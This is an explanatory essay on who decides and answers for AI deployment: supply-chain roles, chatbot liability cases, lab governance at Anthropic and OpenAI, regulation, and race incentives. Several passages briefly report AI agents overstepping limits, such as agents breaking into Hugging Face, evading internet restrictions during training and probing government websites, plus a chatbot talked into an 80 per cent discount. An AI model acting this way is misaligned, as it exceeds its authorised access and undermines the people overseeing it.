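# Who controls AI deployment decisions: profit, power and responsibility for harm

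## What a deployment decision is and who takes part in it

Deployment means putting an AI system to use. An organisation might launch the system publicly, give access to a few chosen customers, publish the model itself, or use the system inside the company that built it. Each time, somebody has to decide whether the system is ready, who gets it, for what purpose and with which safeguards. Companies and public agencies now routinely make these decisions, often about systems that someone else built. When a system causes harm, people disagree about whether the blame belongs to those who made the decisions or, in some sense, to the system. Understanding that disagreement requires knowing fairly exactly who decides what, and the example of a customer-service chatbot can show most of this.

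### From training to a wrong answer

Suppose a small furniture retailer wants a chatbot on its website to answer questions about deliveries and returns. It can't afford to train its own model. Developing a leading general-purpose model, one that can handle many kinds of task, from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence on advanced AI (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). So the retailer pays for access to another company's model and builds its chatbot on top.

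The developer is the organisation that trains the model. It chooses the training data and runs the long first stage of training, in which the model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples. It then trains the model further to steer its behaviour, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer, and it may add filters that block harmful requests or replies. The developer therefore knows what went into the model, which safety problems came up and how the model performed on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues point out that much of this information never leaves the company. Even so, the developer cannot fully predict how the model will behave, and it does not know this retailer's returns policy. A model trained to predict the next word will not always give a shopper correct information, because the two aims only partly overlap.

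The model usually runs on computers owned by a cloud host such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. These companies sell computing power together with deployment and security tools. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, traces how such bundles shape what businesses later in the supply chain build. The host can stop serving the chatbot, although it does not write the chatbot's instructions.

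The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that puts a model to work in a product, service or decision process. It writes the chatbot's standing instructions and chooses which documents the chatbot can draw on. It also decides whether the chatbot only answers questions or can also take actions, such as issuing discount codes, and whether a member of staff checks any of it. The retailer knows its customers and policies but probably knows little about how the model tends to fail. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) give three reasons in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* why such knowledge does not reach the business at the end of the chain. Companies further up keep it confidential, or they do not know that they have created a risk, or the risk comes from how several companies' components interact and appears only once the whole system is running.

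Then a customer opens the chat window. She is the user, the person who gives the deployed system its instructions. She asks whether she can return a made-to-order sofa, and the reply is that she can, within 60 days, for a full refund. But the retailer doesn't accept returns of made-to-order furniture. She buys the sofa and dislikes it, but the retailer refuses to take it back.

| Party | What it decides and can change | What it can know | Can it switch the system off? |
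|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, built-in safeguards, terms of access | Test results and known faults, but little about each business's use | Yes, for every customer, while the model stays on servers it controls |
| Cloud host | Whom it serves, security, the tools it sells | Computing load and account details, usually not whether answers are true | Yes, by ending service, though the deployer may find another host |
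| Deployer | Purpose, instructions, documents, human checks | Its own policies and customers, but few of the model's faults | Yes, on its own site |
| User | What to ask and whether to rely on the answer | Her own purpose, and very little else | No, she can only stop using it |

Users are sometimes less passive than the user's row suggests, and can do a good deal to cause the trouble themselves. In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa recounts a social media post about a small British business whose customer reportedly spent an hour talking its chatbot into a discount. The discount reached 80 per cent, the chatbot generated a coupon code, and the customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds, which the business cancelled.

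AI systems can also harm people who are not using them. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI incidents and company filings, distinguishes the "AI actors" who provide or deploy a system from the "AI subjects" whom it affects. In one of its examples, a group of independent Turkish news outlets lost 60 to 80 per cent of their traffic from Google after the company changed its search algorithms. The outlets were not acting as users of the system, and only Google was in a position to prevent their loss.

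One company often fills several rows of the table. OpenAI does research, supplies models to other firms and deploys its own chatbot, and some cloud hosts also train models. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used software to extract business relationships among about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. The map leaves out private deals, so the real network is presumably denser. The chain can also be longer than in the sofa case, because specialist firms sometimes adapt a model for one trade before it reaches a business like the retailer. With older systems built for a single task, one organisation typically handled everything from the data to the finished product. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) contrasts this with general-purpose AI, where the developer's work is much further from the eventual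 harm.

The terms for these roles are not settled. Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, the developer is a "provider", and a private individual who chats with a bot is not a "deployer". Reed and colleagues use "deployer" only for the firms in between that adapt a model, and call the business that finally runs it the "user". The furniture retailer could be a "deployer" or a "user", depending on whose definitions are used.

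### Which decisions a company can take back

A developer usually deploys a model in stages. It may first use the model internally, where outsiders seldom see it. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have more capable systems in-house than any they offer the public. The developer may then give selected customers access, and later release the model generally through an app or an API (an application programming interface, the channel through which the retailer's website sends questions to the developer's model). Some developers publish the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output. Until the weights are published, the developer can withdraw the model. Boards, executives and sometimes governments have a say in these steps.

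Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, divided the release options into six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API access, downloadable and fully open. Every level has drawbacks in her account. Closed models concentrate power in the companies that hold them, while open ones make risks harder to contain.

How much a developer can undo depends mostly on who has a copy of the model. While a small group of deployers uses the model through an API, the developer can update or shut down every instance with little disruption. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives this as a main reason for releasing models gradually. Toby Shevlane calls the general approach "structured access", which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises as offering a model's capabilities only through an interface the developer controls,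 so that the developer can enforce rules on use, monitor what happens and revoke access.

A developer can technically reverse a general release through an app or API, but this gets harder as more businesses come to depend on the model, because a change to it can break their systems. A deployer that withdraws its own product disrupts much less. The British parcel firm DPD took down its chatbot after it swore at a customer, according to PYMNTS's *In the GenAI Era, Why Are Customer Service Chatbots Dumb?*. A deployer in that position needs nobody's permission, and if it was renting the model, everyone else can keep using it.

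Publishing the weights is different, because the developer cannot recall them. Anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter an open-weight model. Websites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues think deters casual misuse, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. If the furniture retailer had built its chatbot on an open-weight model running on its own computers, the developer could not shut the model off, and the retailer could remove safeguards that it could not change before. Publishing the weights also lets researchers examine the model, and lets organisations that could never afford to train one adapt it, for example to a language that the large developers neglect.

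Even a perfectly reversible release only stops future harm. Shutting down the chatbot does nothing for the customer with the sofa.

### Cause, blame and payment

The question of who is responsible for her loss could mean at least three things: what caused it, who deserves blame for it, and who must pay for it or stop it happening again. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a scheme from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to distinguish causal responsibility, moral responsibility, legal liability and "role-responsibility", meaning the tasks and duties that come with a position.

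Being a cause takes very little. On the test they adopt, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together are enough to produce the outcome. The model's tendency to generate plausible falsehoods passes. So does the retailer's failure to supply the chatbot with its returns policy, if that is what went wrong, and so does the customer's decision to rely on the answer. The chatbot's reply is a cause as well. The test does not rank causes, and finding one settles nothing about fault. (Where a great many people each contribute a little, the difficulty of getting from cause to blame has its own name, the problem of many hands.)

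Porter and colleagues hold that a person or organisation is morally responsible for an outcome only if it caused the outcome voluntarily, without duress, and could reasonably have foreseen it. To deserve blame, it must also have fallen short of a duty or standard of care that others could reasonably expect of it. A retailer that saw its chatbot invent policies and left it running is therefore an obvious candidate for blame, while one that tested the chatbot carefully and then met a fault nobody had reported may not be. The developer's position also depends on what it knew and whether it passed that knowledge on. The customer did nothing wrong by asking a reasonable question and believing the answer. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system such as the chatbot can be a cause and can have tasks, but cannot be blameworthy or liable because it is neither a moral agent nor a legal person.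 They describe this as the standard view in the literature, though not a unanimous one.

Whether a company pays for an error may not depend on whether it caused the error or is legally responsible for it. ConsumerAffairs' *To err is human, also chatbotful* reports that a warranty company admitted its chatbot had "miscommunicated" with a customer, but denied legal responsibility and refused to pay. The customer went to a television station, which contacted the state consumer protection agency. The company then paid, although no one had established who was to blame.

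Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares for bereaved travellers, and he sued. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* recounts that the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Negligence in law means failing to take reasonable care, so the tribunal found the company at fault, but it did not need to identify a person at Air Canada who deserved moral blame.

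The party that pays for a harm may also be the wrong one to prevent it from happening again. The retailer can refund the sofa and correct its documents, but it cannot retrain the model. A sensible division would give each task to whoever can do it. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) proposes roughly this, with developers and deployers each taking on the risks for which they have the information and capability to act, or have substantially more of either than others in the chain. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that software providers have in some settings pushed risk management onto end users who lack practical control over the risks.

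### The operator argument

An AI system's operators are the people and organisations that develop, deploy or use it. According to the operator argument, blame for harm attributed to AI belongs to the operators and not to the system, because only the operators decide whether to build it, release it or put it to a particular use. They usually make these decisions because they expect to gain.

A German court held Google liable for the AI-written summaries in its search results. In a newspaper article published after the ruling, *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) discuss AI agents, which are systems that take actions with little human direction at each step. They argue that these systems are "agents of the person or organization that deploys them". A company that hired human writers would be liable for their inaccuracies. If using software freed it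 from that liability, they argue, the company would have a strong incentive to replace the writers.

In the Google case, the operator's identity is hardly in doubt, since the same company develops the AI and offers it to the public. The sofa case has a developer, a deployer and a user, plus a cloud host that could cut the service off but isn't an "operator" in the usual sense. Under Schneier and Sanders's formula, the operator is the retailer, which is quite likely the smallest company involved and the one least able to change the model. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons also expect courts to start with the company in the retailer's position, at least when the claimant is a consumer, and expect harder disputes when one company builds a tool and another uses it. DLA Piper (2026) warns businesses that they may be unable to argue that a developer or vendor is solely responsible for what a chatbot tells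 consumers.

Others would not place all responsibility on the deployer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a chatbot of this kind as a stack of layers in which different parties hold rights. It argues that recording the retailer as owner of the finished system does not by itself make the retailer responsible for layers it cannot control. Reed and colleagues would keep the business that runs the system as the primary responsible party, but would also weigh the responsibility of the companies behind it according to what each contributed, knew and could have prevented.

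Legislators face the same choice before any harm occurs. Rules about uses of AI apply first to businesses like the retailer, and rules about models apply to developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, prefer to regulate the large companies that develop the most advanced systems, regardless of the model or use. All of these positions are compatible with blaming operators rather than machines, but the furniture retailer's obligations would differ under each.

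## Who can authorise, limit or stop a release

The furniture retailer can take down its chatbot, but the developer decides whether the underlying model goes on sale. At a frontier laboratory (one of the few companies that train the most capable models), the decision passes from testers to safety staff to executives and sometimes to a board, though most of the people involved can only advise.

### From test results to a launch

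Many large developers have published a policy on authorising, limiting or stopping a release. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the companies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections.

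Under the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

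Staff first test the model, trying to draw out everything it can do, because a half-hearted test could miss a dangerous ability that a determined user would find. At OpenAI, the results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of senior staff. According to the framework as quoted by METR, this group approves the "threat models", the scenarios of harm that the thresholds address. The group also advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, but it doesn't decide on the launch. Under version 2 of the framework, which OpenAI published in April 2025, the company's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice. In practice, the decision falls to the chief executive or someone he designates. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the executives' decision, and the board can reverse it.

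A launch therefore needs only the executives' approval. The board can act on a bad decision only if it learns of it in time, which for an open-weight model means before the launch.

These rules may change. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

Anthropic develops the Claude models. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" made the deployment decision together. They had to share it with the board and an outside trust before going ahead, but this did not give the trust a veto. Version 3.0, which replaced that text on 24 February 2026, relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, and weakens Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes chief science officer Jared Kaplan defending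 the weaker commitment by pointing to competitors who would carry on.

Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Meta's policy, among the blunter ones, commits the company to stopping development if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. But each company wrote its own policy, and all twelve provide for revisions. Who controls a company matters a good deal to whether it keeps such a commitment when delay is expensive.

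### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Shareholders of an ordinary company elect its directors, usually with one vote per share, and the directors hire and can dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic has separated ownership from control. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of common stock, two of which matter most here.

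The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Anthropic's only Class T share, which its trustees use to elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither share gives its holder a claim on profits.

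Public investors buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each, but they can't outvote the founders no matter how many they own. Amazon and Google are among the business partners that hold another class of shares with almost no votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

Investors who bought shares in Anthropic's public offering acquired a financial stake but very little say in the company's decisions. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026) put the proceeds at $81.3 billion and the company's value at around $2 trillion.

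The founders' share of the stock is modest compared with their share of the votes. Before the filing, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* relayed a report that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned only about 2 per cent of the company. Financial Express lists holdings for all seven founders that total about 1.7 billion shares, perhaps an eighth of the shares outstanding at the offering. The count includes some options, and the comparison is rough.

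The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares the seven S-1 drafts that Anthropic made public. The first draft left control with the trust and contained no founders' share. A later draft added the share, with no expiry date. Without the founders' share, outside shareholders could in principle have won the seats that the trust doesn't fill.

Each of the seven founders has one vote in the founders' company, so any four can control the share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. According to Lichtenberg, the share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining, while Libnanews' *Anthropic* describes a further 450 days before Anthropic takes it back. Either way, a few people could keep control for a very long time.

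The trust can choose directors, and a board majority can dismiss the chief executive, but the trustees cannot dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. Anthropic's filing also denies them authority over strategy and day-to-day management, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) states that the trust can stop company decisions, but it seems able to do so only by choosing directors willing to stop them.

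A trustee who believed that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model would have to persuade the other trustees. They would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the directors would then have to overrule the executives. This would be a slow way to stop an imminent launch. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says the trust does get advance notice of a few actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The post presumes that this gives the trust's directors a chance to object.

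In early October 2026 the trust did not have a working majority. It had the right to fill four of the seven seats, loops explains, but one had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. In a tie, the chief executive had the deciding vote. The trust could have gained a majority by filling the empty seat.

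The terms of the listing may make the seventh seat harder to fill. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three directors outright and nominates a seventh, whom Anthropic cannot appoint or remove without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders are likely to control that committee. Head Topics is a news aggregator and not a strong source for this level of detail, but its account is consistent with a Reuters report on the KSL website that Anthropic used an exemption from Nasdaq's independence rules to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. If the account is right, the founders can block the director the trust needs for a majority.

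The trust can also be overruled, though the exact terms are hard to establish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can do it together. Employees receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain limited matters. When Anthropic created the trust, lawyers who had worked on its design described what sounds like a different check in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It required a supermajority of stockholders, which would grow as the technology became more powerful. loops found no override in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation as it stood before the listing, and inferred that the mechanism must be in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

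The identity of the people who can overrule the trust matters as much as the size of the vote. Trustees gain nothing when Anthropic's share price rises. Founders and many employees do, so those able to override the trust on a delayed release may have money riding on the result. (The founders have pledged to give most of theirs away.)

Anthropic's directors have some legal room to put safety first. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference with the sale of Twitter. In his view, Elon Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties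 by refusing, even if they thought him the wrong owner, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation could have refused. The article also reports experts' view that the arrangement leaves Anthropic wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to humanity.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, and not to yield to commercial or political pressure, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported. The members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold seats that the trust fills, and they are probably the outsiders best placed to hold Amodei to his promise.

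### OpenAI's foundation and the founder-controlled companies

OpenAI gives a safety body more direct power than Anthropic does. Until October 2025, OpenAI was run by a non-profit whose directors controlled a for-profit subsidiary. The restructuring that month turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed the non-profit the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. It held about 26 per cent of the company when the restructuring closed, slightly less than Microsoft, so here too control is separate from ownership.

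Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set out conditions under which she would not oppose OpenAI's restructuring. The Safety and Security Committee stayed with the foundation. It can require OpenAI to add protections and can halt a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. Anthropic's trust would have to work through the board to stop a particular model, which OpenAI's committee can do itself.

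It is unclear whether the committee would do so. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the foundation's board but could attend the company's board meetings only as an observer. Every other member of the foundation's board, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect. The two boards were legally distinct, but a director who opposed a launch on one would have faced mostly the same people on the other.

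Meta has nothing of this kind. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so the other shareholders cannot remove him. Meta's promise to stop developing a model it cannot make safe therefore depends on directors he can replace. In October 2026 Meta announced a distribution of non-voting shares, which helps preserve his control as the number of shares grows. A shareholder challenged the plan in Delaware's Court of Chancery within days, according to The Legal 500.

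Elon Musk has similar control over xAI, which is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, but Musk kept a majority of the votes.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes. DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down. The laboratory can write its own safety framework and advise against a launch, but it has no separate shareholders or trust to support it if Alphabet's management disagrees.

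| Company | Who chooses the directors | Which safety body has formal power of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust chooses most, the founders in effect the rest | The trust, but only through the directors it elects |
| OpenAI | The foundation | The foundation's safety committee, which can halt a release |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, in effect | None |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Musk, in effect | None |
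| Google (Alphabet) | Page and Brin together, in effect | None |

### How the powers have worked in practice

In November 2023 OpenAI's board used the strongest power a board has and dismissed Altman. According to Fortune (2026), nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reinstated him within days. The directors most concerned with safety left.

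People still disagree about how much safety concerns contributed to Altman's dismissal. Fortune says they were reportedly part of the board's motive. The law firm WilmerHale, which later reviewed the episode for OpenAI, concluded that the cause was a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not worries about product safety or the pace of development. Either way, the board had the legal authority to dismiss him. No governance document gave employees a veto, but the board couldn't run the company without them. They had another employer ready to hire them and, in many cases, a planned sale of their shares at stake.

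In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI held back its own models without any visible revolt. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. Reuters reported that OpenAI had paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet tighter controls. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for deployment. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*.

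OpenAI then released Astra anyway, with restrictions. On 1 September it named Astra its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, and two days later it began giving access to a limited set of organisations, before opening the model to paying customers. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking, while a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. The Preparedness Framework allows the release of a Critical model if its safeguards are adequate, and it leaves that judgment to OpenAI's leadership, subject to the board.

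Within weeks OpenAI widened the pause, and by 25 September it had promised to suspend all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, such as a web browser. Press accounts differ on what prompted this. The Press Trust of India attributed it to an agent that had got round internet restrictions during a training run on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

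The news reports attribute these decisions to OpenAI as a company, so it is hard to say which person or body made them. Safety staff may have recommended a pause that Altman accepted, or the foundation's committee may have insisted on it, and these would be very different tests of the system. OpenAI does not appear to have announced an end to the September pause by early October. It had promised to resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so OpenAI itself decides when that condition has been met.

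Formal powers to stop a release matter only when the chief executive wants to go ahead and someone else thinks he shouldn't. The one prominent case so far of a board overruling a chief executive at one of these companies was in 2023.

### What governments can stop

The European Union has the clearest legal power over a general-purpose model. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. It can also fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026. But the Commission does not license models before launch, so it will generally intervene after a developer has decided to release one. An order to recall an open-weight model can achieve little by then.

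American states have so far relied mostly on disclosure. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The law, as quoted by METR, requires the framework to describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. Developers must also report serious safety incidents and explain how they use outside assessors. An assessor under this law can criticise a company's tests but has no authority to block a launch. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on published safety plans and incident reports. Neither law requires a state official to approve a model before release.

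California can still penalise a developer that publishes a framework and ignores it, whereas a developer that ignores a purely voluntary policy mainly risks embarrassment. But because developers write their own frameworks, a cautious company may have to comply with more than a careless one.

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press and *Forbes*, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. If a signatory released a model against its auditor's advice, the accord would provide no legal means of withdrawing the model.

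Board committees and auditors could still matter, particularly at Meta and xAI, where a controlling founder otherwise faces little organised opposition. An auditor who resigned in protest would at least alert people outside the company. An auditor's influence would depend largely on who hires them, who can dismiss them, and whether they see the model before launch.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

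Governments also buy AI systems, and a large customer may object that a developer's limits are too strict. Such an objection led to a public dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense in early 2026. Moran still listed the dispute among the company's controversies when its shares began trading in November.

The Defense Department was already using Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of people in the United States and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement. The department wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, a label the government had generally reserved for suppliers with links to foreign adversaries. The label can also bar defence contractors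 from using a company's products in their military work.

The department argued partly that elected officials and the military chain of command, not a private supplier, are accountable for how the country fights. Officials maintained that existing law already prohibited unlawful surveillance and that the department had its own rules on autonomous weapons. They considered it unacceptable for a company to add its own veto. Government lawyers also warned that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation, as a developer that runs its own servers can ordinarily do to a commercial customer. Anthropic replied that it had no such access to models running on the military's classified systems.

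Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable to control weapons without a person involved, and that the law had not caught up with surveillance by AI. For example, an agency can legally buy many separate records about someone, and a capable model could very cheaply combine them into a detailed picture of that person's life. Anthropic did not claim a right to direct military operations. It did object to the designation, which it saw as punishment for taking a public position. The department was free to buy from a competitor, and OpenAI announced an agreement with it within hours of Hegseth's decision.

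A supplier may reasonably refuse to sell a product for a use it thinks unsafe, and a government may reasonably refuse to depend on a supplier that reserves that right. Neither is a reason to let the government discourage other companies from dealing with the supplier.

The courts divided along similar lines. Anthropic brought two cases because the department had relied on two statutes. In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted a preliminary injunction, which blocked the measures before her while the case continued. She reasoned that if the department was worried about the chain of command, it could stop using Claude, and that the wider measures looked like retaliation. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other statute. The judges gave more weight to the military's control over its technology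 during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses. They did not finally decide whether the designation was lawful, and they expedited the case. After those two orders, Anthropic could go on working with other federal agencies but remained shut out of defence contracts.

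## How profit and competition affect when and how models are released

The executives who approve a launch are also responsible for their company's revenue. Delaying a release loses sales, while other people may bear much of the harm if the release goes wrong. The strength of the incentive to release early depends on how much of that harm the company would bear itself and on what its rivals are doing.

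### One company deciding alone

Suppose a developer has finished a model and would gain B by releasing it now. With probability p, the release causes harm of size L. The developer expects to bear a share a of that harm, through compensation, fines and lost business. The rest is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one who decides. A developer that cares only about money will release the model if

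B > a × p × L

If it had to count everyone's losses as its own, it would release the model only if

B > p × L

Suppose a developer would gain $100 million from releasing a model, the release has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $50 billion disaster, and the developer expects to bear 10 per cent of the damage. The expected harm is $500 million, of which the developer's share is $50 million. The developer releases the model because it expects to come out $50 million ahead, even though the total expected harm is five times its gain. It would withhold the model only if it expected to bear more than 20 per cent of the damage.

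The same gap affects testing. Suppose a few more weeks of tests would halve the probability of disaster. That would reduce the expected harm by $250 million, but the developer would save only $25 million of that. If the delay would cost it $40 million in sales, it will skip the tests, even though the reduction in expected harm is more than six times the lost sales.

The comparison leaves out the customers' gains, which may be large. If the release is worth more than another $400 million to them, society should want it too. A company that paid for all the harm but kept only a small part of the benefit could be too cautious. The formula therefore predicts reckless releases only when the harm to outsiders exceeds the benefit to them. Nobody knows p or L for a frontier model well enough to check whether it does.

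The developer's share, a, is a little easier to discuss. Insurers often make a company feel the cost of a risk in advance, because they charge more for dangerous activities. Anthropic has warned investors that this may not work for AI. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company doubts that any single insurer, or possibly the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic incident. (A loss may also exceed everything the company owns, which limits what it can ever pay.)

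Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes the filing for covering AI's risks to shareholders but leaving out its risks to everyone else. A prospectus is meant to inform investors about risks to their investment, so the omission isn't a sign of bad faith. But readers of the filing learn only about the harm that could fall on the developer, and little about the total.

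### Adding a rival

A developer with a rival has more reason to release early, because the rival may take the market while it waits. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

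A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins and its AI works, the losers get 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. The easiest case is the one where no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose all teams start at the same safety level s, and one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it on average and a rival's victory is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win is worth the difference, s × e. The gain from cutting is therefore εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has made its own disaster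 more likely, at a cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, each chooses s = 1/5, and the chance rises to 80 per cent. Teams have a strong incentive to reduce precautions here because, when μ = 1, the weakest possible team can catch the strongest by dropping all of its own.

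If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', the weaker teams take the bigger risks. If everyone knows everything, only the gap between the top two teams matters. The leader sets its safety at that gap divided by e, which is as safe as it can be without tempting the second team to overtake it by taking more risks. The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | No capability known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
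|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In the table, extra teams increase the danger and lower enmity reduces it. A higher μ, which makes skill count for more and corner-cutting for less, also reduces it. But when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, extra teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team, and the strongest teams don't need to take risks.

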